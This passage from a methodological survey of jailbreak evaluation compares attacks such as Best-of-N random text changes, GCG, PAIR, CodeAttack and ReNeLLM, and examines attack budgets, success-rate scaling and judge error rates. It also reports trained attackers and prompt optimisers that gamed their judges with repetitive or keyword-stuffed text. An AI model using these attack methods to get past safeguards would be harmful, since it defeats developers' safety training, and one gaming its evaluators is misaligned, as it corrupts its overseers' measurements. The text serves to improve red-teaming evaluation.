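Beyer and colleagues also found that the number of responses sampled per request can change which target looks safer. Under GCG, with one response per request, Gemma 3 1B complied with 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 37%. With 50 responses, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Gemma apparently refuses nearly every request most of the time but not always, while Llama is more consistent on the requests it refuses.

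Beyer and colleagues' results on temperature differ from those of Chouldechova and colleagues. When Beyer and colleagues resampled unmodified requests 1,000 times, success peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it because the responses became incoherent. The two experiments used different models and judges, and a judge that counts incoherent text as a success would make high temperatures look more effective than they are. The temperature of a resampling baseline therefore needs tuning.

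### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Resampling works poorly when the target gives nearly the same refusal every time. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) got more variation by also changing the request. Their program randomly alters the request's characters, for example by changing capitalisation, while keeping the text readable. It sends the result, has a judge check the response, and repeats with a new random version until one works or N versions have failed. It learns nothing from the failures, uses no attacker model and needs no access to the target's weights.

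Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N jailbreaking on 159 HarmBench requests, with N = 10,000 attempts per request, and reviewed by hand every response that the judge flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. Sending each request once, unmodified, succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than half of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts.

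At 500 attempts each, random changes succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resampling the unmodified text, depending on the model. They also kept much of their effect at temperature 0, where the success rate on the text models fell by anywhere from under 1 point to about 28 points. Best-of-N is therefore a better control than plain resampling for a learned attacker with a large budget, because it includes the benefit of trying many different texts but no skill in writing them.

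The texts that best-of-N search finds are not reliable. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent successful texts 100 times at temperature 1, the texts worked only about 30% of the time on average, so many of the original successes were partly luck. A best-of-N success rate measures how often the search finds a text that works once, which can be far higher than how often that text would work again.

An attacker can use its attempts to try new texts or to draw new responses to the same text, and the choice can change the success rate. Suppose that, for some goal, one altered text in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. Trying ten different texts once each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Trying one text ten times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because the attacker has probably picked a text that never works.

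Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats the two numbers separately, with N altered texts and M responses to each. If p_{g,a} is the chance that text a achieves goal g, then

$$\text{ASR}(N,M) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[1-\left(\mathbb{E}_a\left[(1-p_{g,a})^M\right]\right)^N\right]$$

When every text has a small chance of success and M is small, the result depends almost entirely on the total, N × M. With larger M, the two budgets give different results, as in the imaginary example. A paper that reports "300 attempts" should therefore specify whether it used 300 texts or fewer texts with several responses each.

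### How success grows with the budget

For any one goal, the chance that all K attempts fail shrinks exponentially with K, but the failure rate over a whole benchmark usually falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, partly with the Best-of-N data. Attacks on the easy goals succeed within a few attempts, so almost all the remaining failures come from goals with a tiny per-attempt success probability p. If the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the overall failure rate falls in proportion to K^(−b), a power law. With b = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts still leave 40% of the failures.

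Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this to predict expensive results from cheap ones. They made n attempts at each goal and fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the goals' chances of success. One of its parameters, α, plays the role of b, so the ASR at a larger budget N follows from

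$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

One estimate of the ASR at 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per goal, had an average error of 1.7 points over 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Putting each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K gave an average error of 12 points. That method gives a goal with no success in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding, although its true chance may be one in 500 per attempt. An experimenter who can't run a baseline at the learned attacker's full budget could use the more accurate estimate instead of leaving the baseline at one attempt.

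Biroli disputes that the curve is a true power law. In his model the exponent grows slowly with the budget, so a fixed exponent fitted to few attempts would predict too many failures at a large budget. His model, fitted on at most 100 altered texts per request, predicted results at 10,000. Most of his experiments added noise to the target's internal representation of the text, which an outside user can't do, though he found the same structure with character changes. Some earlier forecasts were too low, as his model implies. Hughes and colleagues underestimated the final ASR on the most vulnerable models, and Feng and colleagues predicted 89.4% for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where the measured rate was 92.6%. Extrapolation can expose a large mismatch in budgets, but it isn't accurate enough to settle a lead of two or three points.

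Feng and colleagues also compared random text changes with two learned attackers. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write suffixes against Llama 3 8B, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. These are their results on GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

| Attack | Best-of-200 ASR | Best-of-1,000 ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
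| Random text changes | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 98.8% | 99.97% |

ADV-LLM beat random changes when each had one attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth and were still ahead at 1,000. Whether this kind of training helps therefore depends on the number of attempts, which results for a single budget would not show. ADV-LLM was also at a disadvantage because it was attacking a model other than the one it had trained on. On Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of its training target, it reached 100% at 1,000 attempts, against 97.6% for random changes.

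A curve of ASR against attempts shows both the ASR at a given budget and the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. At 1,000 attempts, Jailbreak-R1 leads random changes by only 7 points, partly because neither can go above 100%. But it reached 83.7% with 20 attempts and 93.3% with 50, levels that random changes needed roughly 200 and 1,000 attempts to match. On this target, Jailbreak-R1 needs about a tenth to a twentieth as many attempts, a large advantage that is hard to see from the results at 1,000 attempts alone. The comparison doesn't include Jailbreak-R1's starting model without the training, so it doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from learning.

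### What a budget should count

So far an attempt has meant one response from the target. Attacks also use other resources, and two attacks with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another.

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target calls | Exposure to rate limits and bans | The attacker's own work |
| Attacker calls | How often a model writes or revises an attack | The size of that model |
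| Tokens | The length of the texts | The price and computation per token |
| Computation | Gradient steps and model size | Limits on access to the target |
| Money | What the attacker pays for services | Staff time and, often, local hardware |
| Training queries | Target calls before the test begins | How many goals will share them |

*Fair ASR* uses target calls as its main unit because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them, even when the target's size is secret. It counts each generated response as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and every response to a batched request. It records attacker calls separately because some attacks make fewer target calls by having the attacker model rewrite a text many times before sending it, which a single total would hide. The protocol doesn't measure tokens, prices or the work of writing templates by hand.

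For agents, "query" also needs a definition, because one prompt injection attempt may run the agent through an entire task, during which it calls its underlying model several times.

Beyer and colleagues instead measured computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. One GCG optimisation step takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses, and one PAIR step about as much as generating 35, although the PAIR figure depends on the attacker model. With default settings, GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computation on its single final response. Moving some computation from optimisation to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 points with the same total computation. In other cases, this change matched the original success rate with up to 100 times less computation.

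GCG's 33-point lead over plain resampling may depend on whether the budget is counted in responses or computation. Each method got 50 responses, but GCG had also run 250 optimisation steps, which took roughly as much computation as 23,000 responses. Beyer and colleagues report plain resampling only up to 1,000 responses, where it reached 65%, so their results don't show whether GCG would still lead at equal computation. Computation is the relevant budget for an attacker who has the target's weights and pays for hardware, while the number of responses matters more to one whose account may be suspended after 50 suspicious requests.

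They also tested whether search attacks improve through feedback, as claimed. They took the text from each step of an attack, sampled 50 responses to it, and compared its success with that of the text from the first step. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, produced consistently better texts over time. The other attacks may have owed much of their success to making more attempts.

An attack can make more target calls than another and still cost less money. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, compares two search attacks, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON, on 18 HarmBench goals with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. GPTFuzzer made 9,000 target calls and PAPILLON 6,600, but fees for the outside model that helped them were $0.47 for GPTFuzzer and $2.70 for PAPILLON. GPTFuzzer tries each template it writes on all 18 goals, which spreads the cost of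 writing it, while PAPILLON writes separate texts for each goal. GPTFuzzer also achieved 15 goals to PAPILLON's 4, though with only 18 goals the success rates are a rough guide at best. GPTFuzzer started from 25 templates that people had already written, and the $0.47 excludes the cost of that work.

### Who pays for the training

A learned attacker raises the same question about shared costs on a larger scale. If training takes T target calls, the finished attacker makes c calls per goal, and someone uses it on G goals, the average cost is

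$$\text{calls per goal} = \frac{T}{G}+c$$

Suppose a learned attacker takes 100,000 calls to train and then needs 10 calls per goal to reach a success rate that an untrained baseline reaches with 260. If training calls are included, the learned attacker uses about 639 calls per goal on 159 goals. Both methods use 260 calls per goal at 400 goals, and at 10,000 goals the learned attacker uses 20.

Spreading T across goals in this way is fair if the attacker's weights stay fixed after training and it works on goals that it did not train on. A developer who checks every new version of a model against thousands of goals may meet these conditions, provided the attacker still works on the new versions. If each version requires fresh training, T must be counted again for each one. G should be the number of goals that someone would realistically attack, not the number in the benchmark. For a criminal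 with one goal, G is 1 and all of T counts toward that goal.

When an attacker trains on the same goal that it is scored on, all of the training counts toward the budget for that goal. AutoInject's 260 queries per pair, for example, include the training. Counting only the last successful query would have left out almost all of the queries the attack used.

Training against a stand-in model complicates the accounting. ADV-LLM made no calls to GPT-4.1-mini during training, so its developers didn't risk a ban there, but they still paid for the training computation. Someone who downloads a finished attacker avoids both, just as someone who copies a published template avoids the work of writing it. It is therefore better to report training queries separately and name the model that received them, so that readers can divide those queries by the number of goals that fits their own case. The same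 applies to a template that researchers picked by trying many candidates on the target, because those trials were also a form of training.

### The attacker with unlimited tries

Many researchers defend large budgets by arguing that real attackers have them. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can automate thousands of parallel attempts and needs only one success. These attempts can also be inexpensive. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to run Best-of-N on GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request, and reached a 50% attack success rate. However, *Fair ASR* notes that commercial providers limit the rate of requests and may warn or suspend accounts that send many suspicious ones. It is uncertain how much those measures slow a determined attacker with several accounts, and they don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

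The threat is realistic enough to justify testing targets with large budgets, but that doesn't justify giving the large budget only to the learned attacker. Someone with 260 attempts could also use them to try a template, random text changes or an untrained model, and would want to know which method works best.

Unlimited attempts would remove most of the differences between attacks. As K grows, the best-of-K ASR approaches the share of goals with a nonzero chance of success. Learning would then matter only if it made some goals possible that a simpler attack could never achieve through repetition. This is hard to show by experiment, because zero successes in 260 independent attempts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of about 1.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 60 more attempts.

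Unlimited tries are also less plausible for prompt injection than for jailbreaking. A jailbreaker can read each response and try again at once, but an injection can work only when the victim's agent reads the planted text, and the attacker doesn't control how often that happens. The attacker might instead search for a successful text on a private copy of the agent and plant it once. The useful number is then the one-shot ASR of that text on fresh runs. The low reliability of Best-of-N's successful texts suggests that this ASR could be much lower than the success rate of the search.

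## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Even with equal budgets, two attacks of the same real strength can get different scores, because a judge may make more mistakes on one attack's outputs than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in a formula. With one attempt per goal,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, the share of goals the attack achieves under the researchers' intended definition of success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

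Suppose a template and a learned attacker both truly succeed on 20% of goals, and the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both. Its FPR is 0.05 on the template's outputs and 0.25 on the learned attacker's. The template's expected score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22%, and the learned attacker's is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 38%. The learned attacker's apparent 16-point lead comes entirely from the judge's higher FPR on its outputs.

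A judge's mistakes can skew the comparison even when the same judge scores both attacks and is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false successes on the first target and mostly missed successes on the second. They also cite real cases in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, and the classifier in the Generation Exploitation study counted responses containing only special marker tokens as successes until its developers filtered them out.

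### Error rates on real outputs

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from Llama 2 7B Chat and half from Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of the researchers also labelled every response and found 48 successes. The paper's counts for four of the judges give these rates.

| Judge | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
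| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation (content filter) | 27% | 4.5% |

The phrase search had a false positive rate of only 2.7%, but real successes were so rare that 27 of the 68 responses it accepted were false successes.

The errors also changed which target looked safer. By the human labels, GCG succeeded at nearly the same rate on both targets, with 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it rejected 14 of Llama 3's responses to misinformation requests, which the researcher had counted as successes. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The choice of judge didn't affect a comparison between attacks where the gap was much larger. Under all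 eight judges, a second attack, which edits the target's internal activations to suppress refusals, scored at least 58 points higher than GCG.

### Avoiding a refusal and getting useful content

Judges also disagree because they define success differently. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes avoiding a refusal from obtaining useful harmful content. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

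Their judge, StrongREJECT, decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, covering 17 jailbreaks. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by an average of 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.39. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier each overestimated success by about 0.01, and their rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.82.

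A search for refusal phrases can rank attacks backwards because the jailbreaks that best prevent refusals also tend to damage the answers. Souly and colleagues found this pattern in two tests. The first used Dolphin, a model without safety training, so a worse answer must reflect lost ability rather than reluctance. The second gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks.

An attack doesn't always have to produce useful content to count as a success. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard holds may reasonably count any earnest attempt to comply, as HarmBench does, while someone estimating what a criminal would gain needs to know whether the answer works. Many papers don't choose between these standards. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

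### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge can change an attack's success rate. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests. They scored the results with three judges: a search for refusal phrases, the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the success rates over all 150 combinations of request and model.

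| Attack | Phrase search | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
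| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unmodified request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that the scoring model selected, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier gives translation far more credit than Qwen3-30B does but gives DeepInception none, so a difference in strictness between the judges doesn't explain the table either.

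If Qwen3-30B's labels for the translation attack are correct, the phrase search counted at least 140 of 146 failures as successes, an FPR of about 96%. On Wan and colleagues' GCG responses, the same kind of search had an FPR of 2.7%. The two figures use different reference labels, and the translation attack had four tries per request, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An error rate measured on one attack can therefore be very different from the rate on another.

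The table is poor evidence about which attack is best. The attacks were allowed between one and 25 responses each, and the three procedures may not have scored the same responses. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks to five responses each on Vicuna, DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% to 66% and rewriting's fell from 64% to 16%, though they also cut the number of separate rewriting searches. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting. It also wrote the persuasive prompts, which ranked first under its own scoring, and guided PAIR's search, though PAIR ranked only sixth.

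Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% by the phrase search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B, while an informal manual check found about 42%. Resampling did succeed on some requests, but the phrase search counted more than twice as many successes as the manual check, partly because it accepted incoherent text.

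### False successes across many attempts

The more attempts an attack makes at a goal, the more likely the judge is to wrongly count one as a success. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, independently each time, an attack that never succeeds will still get credit for about 40% of goals after 50 attempts at each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the largest set of human labels on this problem. It covers 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and several attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. People labelled 6,642 responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had accepted as successful, and by the paper's counts they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but its distribution of ratings fits the counts. The standard wasn't demanding, since labellers counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run.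 Four other judges were right little more than half the time on average when they classified an evenly balanced subset of these responses.

This can be true even though Souly and colleagues report good results for StrongREJECT. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.04 accepts 0.9% of responses correctly and about 4% wrongly, so only 19% of the responses it accepts are harmful. The labelled set also contains only responses that one judge had accepted. This leaves out most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right, so judges can be near chance on these hard cases without being near chance on all responses.

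In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after a correction that multiplied each ASR by the share of accepted responses that were actually harmful. That correction is probably too harsh on Best-of-N. It counts the attack as failing on a goal if one accepted response turns out to be harmless, even though other accepted responses to the same goal may be harmful. An attacker with a better judge would also have kept trying. Hughes and colleagues checked accepted responses by hand in their own Best-of-N experiments and still found an ASR of 89% on GPT-4o.

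### Training against a judge

A learned attacker is especially exposed to these errors because the judge's verdict is usually its reward. Suppose an attacker can write either clear attacks, which truly succeed on 20% of goals, or confusing ones, which succeed on 5%. If the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both and its FPR is 0.05 on clear attacks and 0.25 on confusing ones, it marks 22% of the clear attacks and 28% of the confusing ones as successful. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the attacker towards confusing attacks. If the same judge gives the final score, switching from clear to confusing attacks raises the measured success rate by 6 points while the real rate falls by 15.

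A template can't adapt in this way, because its text is fixed before the judge scores anything. It can still exploit a judge's weakness by accident, as the translation attack did. A researcher who picks the best-scoring of many templates will favour those that exploit such weaknesses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning that found a repetitive text with a high numerical score. The text exploited a known bias of language models, so its score was not evidence that the defence had failed. This also happens outside red teaming. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that optimised prompts for software agents began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords that the judge weighted heavily.

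Judge-guided search may have a similar problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to choose its suffixes. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge, JailJudge, scored 0.64 at separating harmful from harmless content for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, where 0.5 is chance. This is only indirect evidence about learned attackers, because GCG-REINFORCE optimises a text, not an attacker's weights.

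Training doesn't always find a judge's flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models on problems with known answers, using only a language-model judge as the reward. One judge was deliberately built to accept any answer without the usual box around the result. A model seeded with unboxed answers began exploiting this flaw at step 150, but an unseeded model produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. The paper measures exploitation as the rise in wrongly accepted answers since the start of training, which separates what the model learned from the judge's initial errors. The equivalent for an attacker is to compare the judge's FPR on the trained attacker's outputs with its FPR on the frozen control's.

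It also matters whether the reward is a probability or a yes-or-no verdict. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models to give safer answers, so the models could benefit from harmful answers that the judge missed. When the reward was the judge's estimated probability that an answer was safe, the amount of harm that the judge confidently missed fell or showed no clear change in every run, by their main measure. It rose in both runs that used a yes-or-no reward. An attacker would benefit from the opposite error, a harmless answer that the judge calls harmful. This judge never made that error with high confidence on the human-labelled test responses.

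There is also some evidence that the judge matters less when it only guides an attack. Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge that gave feedback to their prompted attackers didn't affect the attackers' success over large numbers of attempts. However, the feedback didn't change the attackers' weights, so they had less opportunity to specialise in one judge's mistakes.

None of these experiments scores a learned attacker with both its training judge and an independent one. Doing so would directly test whether the attacker had learned its training judge's mistakes, especially if both judges also scored the frozen control. If the attacker's lead over the control shrank under the independent judge, the size of the drop would estimate how much of the lead came from learning those mistakes.

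### Goals that aren't harmful

The ASR can be misleading even when a judge classifies every response correctly, because some benchmarks contain requests that any model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from Chu and colleagues' study. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. Souly and colleagues found that another list included a request for ideas about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses.

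Harmless goals raise every attack's score and make the differences between attacks look smaller. If 30% of goals are harmless and the target always answers them, an attack that succeeds on 20% of the harmful goals scores 44% and one that succeeds on 60% scores 72%, so a threefold advantage shrinks to less than twofold.

Other goals are impossible to achieve or nearly identical to one another. One list includes a request for a cancer diagnosis that doesn't give the symptoms. AdvBench has 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, so an attack that works only on this subject gets credit 24 times. Souly and colleagues replaced such lists with 313 distinct requests that current models refused and that a person with internet access could produce a good answer to within an hour.

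Whether a goal belongs on the list has to depend on the request itself, not on whether the target answers it without an attack, because some models readily answer harmful requests.

### What a program can check

AgentDojo's program-based checks avoid many of these problems, because an injection doesn't count as a success merely for making the agent sound obedient. Language-model judges sometimes make that mistake. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), human auditors agreed with 94% and 98% of the verdicts they checked from two judges of attacks on agents. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success although the required effect hadn't occurred.

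Program-based scoring also limits what a learned attacker can gain from a flawed reward. AutoInject trains partly on a feedback model's judgments, but its final score depends only on the program. An attack that the feedback model rates highly but that fails the program's check uses up queries without raising the ASR.

A program detects only what its author wrote it to detect. If the goal is to email a password to a stranger and the agent posts it on a public website instead, a check of the outbox finds nothing. A program that requires every part of a goal to be completed misses partial harm, as happened when GPT-4o completed only half of AgentDojo's hotel goal. *AgentRedBench* (2026) gives partial success its own category, which covered 27 of the 178 attempts in one sample. A program that checks only the final state can also wrongly count an attack as successful when the agent would have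 reached that state without it.

An attack can produce the correct tool call and still be unrealistic, for example if the attacker changed text that no outsider could control. *GPT-Red* therefore uses programs and language models to reject invalid attacks during training, and gives them no reward. For jailbreaks, where a program usually can't tell whether an answer is harmful, it also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation.

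### Separate judges and human labels

The simplest protection is to have the final scoring done by a judge that played no part in training or selecting the attacks. *REPRO* (2026) keeps revising each attack until a Qwen3-8B judge accepts it, then compares that judge with others. The Qwen judge and GPT-4 disagreed in 60 cases, and in 54 of those it was GPT-4 that recorded a success. *AgentRedBench* used one model as both attacker and judge, so it had a second model rescore 178 attempts. The two models agreed on whether any harm had occurred in 92% of the attempts, and when they disagreed, the second usually reported more harm. Neither result suggests that the original judge was unusually lenient.

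A second judge can make the same mistakes as the first, so a panel of judges can agree and still be wrong. The judge that Lee and colleagues studied confidently missed 30 harmful responses on one test set, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about three. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right only 17% of the time when all the other judges were wrong about a response.

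Only human labels can reveal shared mistakes. The labelled sample should include responses from every attack in the comparison, including ones the judge rejected, because labels on accepted responses alone can't show how many successes the judge missed. Labellers shouldn't know which attack produced a response. Researchers should finish adjusting the judge before they measure its errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it and 52% on the full set.

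With a TPR and FPR for each attack, a researcher can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the learned attacker that scored 38%, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 20%, the correct rate. But if the FPR of 0.25 came from 100 failed responses, its standard error would be about 4 points, which alone adds a standard error of about 5 points to the estimated success rate. A few dozen labels per attack are enough to reveal a severe failure like the translation result, but too few to confirm a lead of a few points.

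For a best-of-K score, the judge's TPR and FPR must be measured per goal, because its error rate on single responses is a poor guide to its error rate when it chooses among hundreds. People should check the response that led the judge to count each goal as a success. If the judge was wrong about that response, they need to check the other attempts before counting the goal as a failure.

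## Results on jailbreaks

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) compared prompted and learned attackers before the current jailbreak benchmarks existed. In it, one language model wrote questions meant to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The questions it wrote after reinforcement learning succeeded far more often than those it wrote with prompting alone, but they were more repetitive.

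The benchmarks that followed concentrated on hand-written texts and search. HarmBench included a collection of human-written jailbreaks. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories (Robey, 2024, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*). Its tests included a single popular template, AIM, which broke some models but not others. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same split on a wider range of models. In that study, AIM succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and on all requests to DeepSeek-V3, but on none to Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

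Since then, researchers have started to give simple and complex attacks equal budgets, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning are back in the comparison.

### Eleven attacks with a shared limit on calls

*Fair ASR* compares eleven attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with at most 100 target calls per request. Three are collections of templates: CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task, CipherChat encodes it in schemes such as Morse code, and DeepInception wraps it in nested fiction. Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. The other seven use a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write or revise attacks. The judge is Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. None of the eleven updates an attacker's weights, so the experiment compares templates with prompting and search rather than with learned attackers.

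| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average of five targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CipherChat (5 encodings) | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
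| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% |
| DeepInception (8 templates) | 56.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 24.1% |

CodeAttack got this result with at most eight calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of its templates reached 62% with a single call, more than PAIR or Best-of-N reached with ten. The gap at small budgets is even clearer on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. With ten calls, TAP averaged 45.2%, Best-of-N 38.4% and PAIR 36.8% over the five targets, while CodeAttack's eight templates averaged 91.2%.

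Only ReNeLLM beat the best templates, and it is partly a template itself. An attacker model rewrites the request, for example by misspelling or reordering words, and a program then places the result in one of three hand-written scenarios, such as an unfinished piece of code. ReNeLLM averaged only 3.9 target calls per request, but it makes many calls to the attacker model. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B in the JailbreakBench runs, it used one target call and about 17 attacker calls per request, compared with 13 target calls and 7 attacker calls for PAIR.

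Best-of-N's lead over the other attacks that use a language model depends on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Best-of-N's lead over Rainbow Teaming is also doubtful. Rainbow Teaming scored zero on gpt-oss-120b here, but 47% on the same model with JailbreakBench's requests and 22% on HarmBench with a different attacker model, so the zero may come from a failed run. Without that target, Best-of-N averages 83.9% and Rainbow Teaming 82.4%. The paper also contains a second set of HarmBench results for Best-of-N, apparently from a separate run, with an average of 78.4% instead of 81.3%, so gaps of two or three points in this table mean little.

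CipherChat's high rate needs checking by hand. One of its five encodings is Base64, and Chu and colleagues found that a plain Base64 attack succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. CipherChat should succeed more often because it gets five tries and adds more than an encoding, but its rate could also be high because the judge misclassifies garbled text as harmful.

The attacker models were small too. *Fair ASR* repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and reached the same broad conclusions, but Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a much more capable attacker model would have raised the success rates for PAIR and TAP. The rates for templates would not have changed, because templates don't use an attacker model.

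### The same templates on newer models

The templates did much worse on newer commercial models. In another experiment, *Fair ASR* allowed 20 calls for each JailbreakBench request and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
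| TAP | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 83% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 98% | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The change of judge can't explain most of CodeAttack's fall. On gpt-oss-120b, the same eight templates and requests gave 82% with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and 76% with GPT-4o. The newer models are harder to break with these templates, which had been public since 2024.

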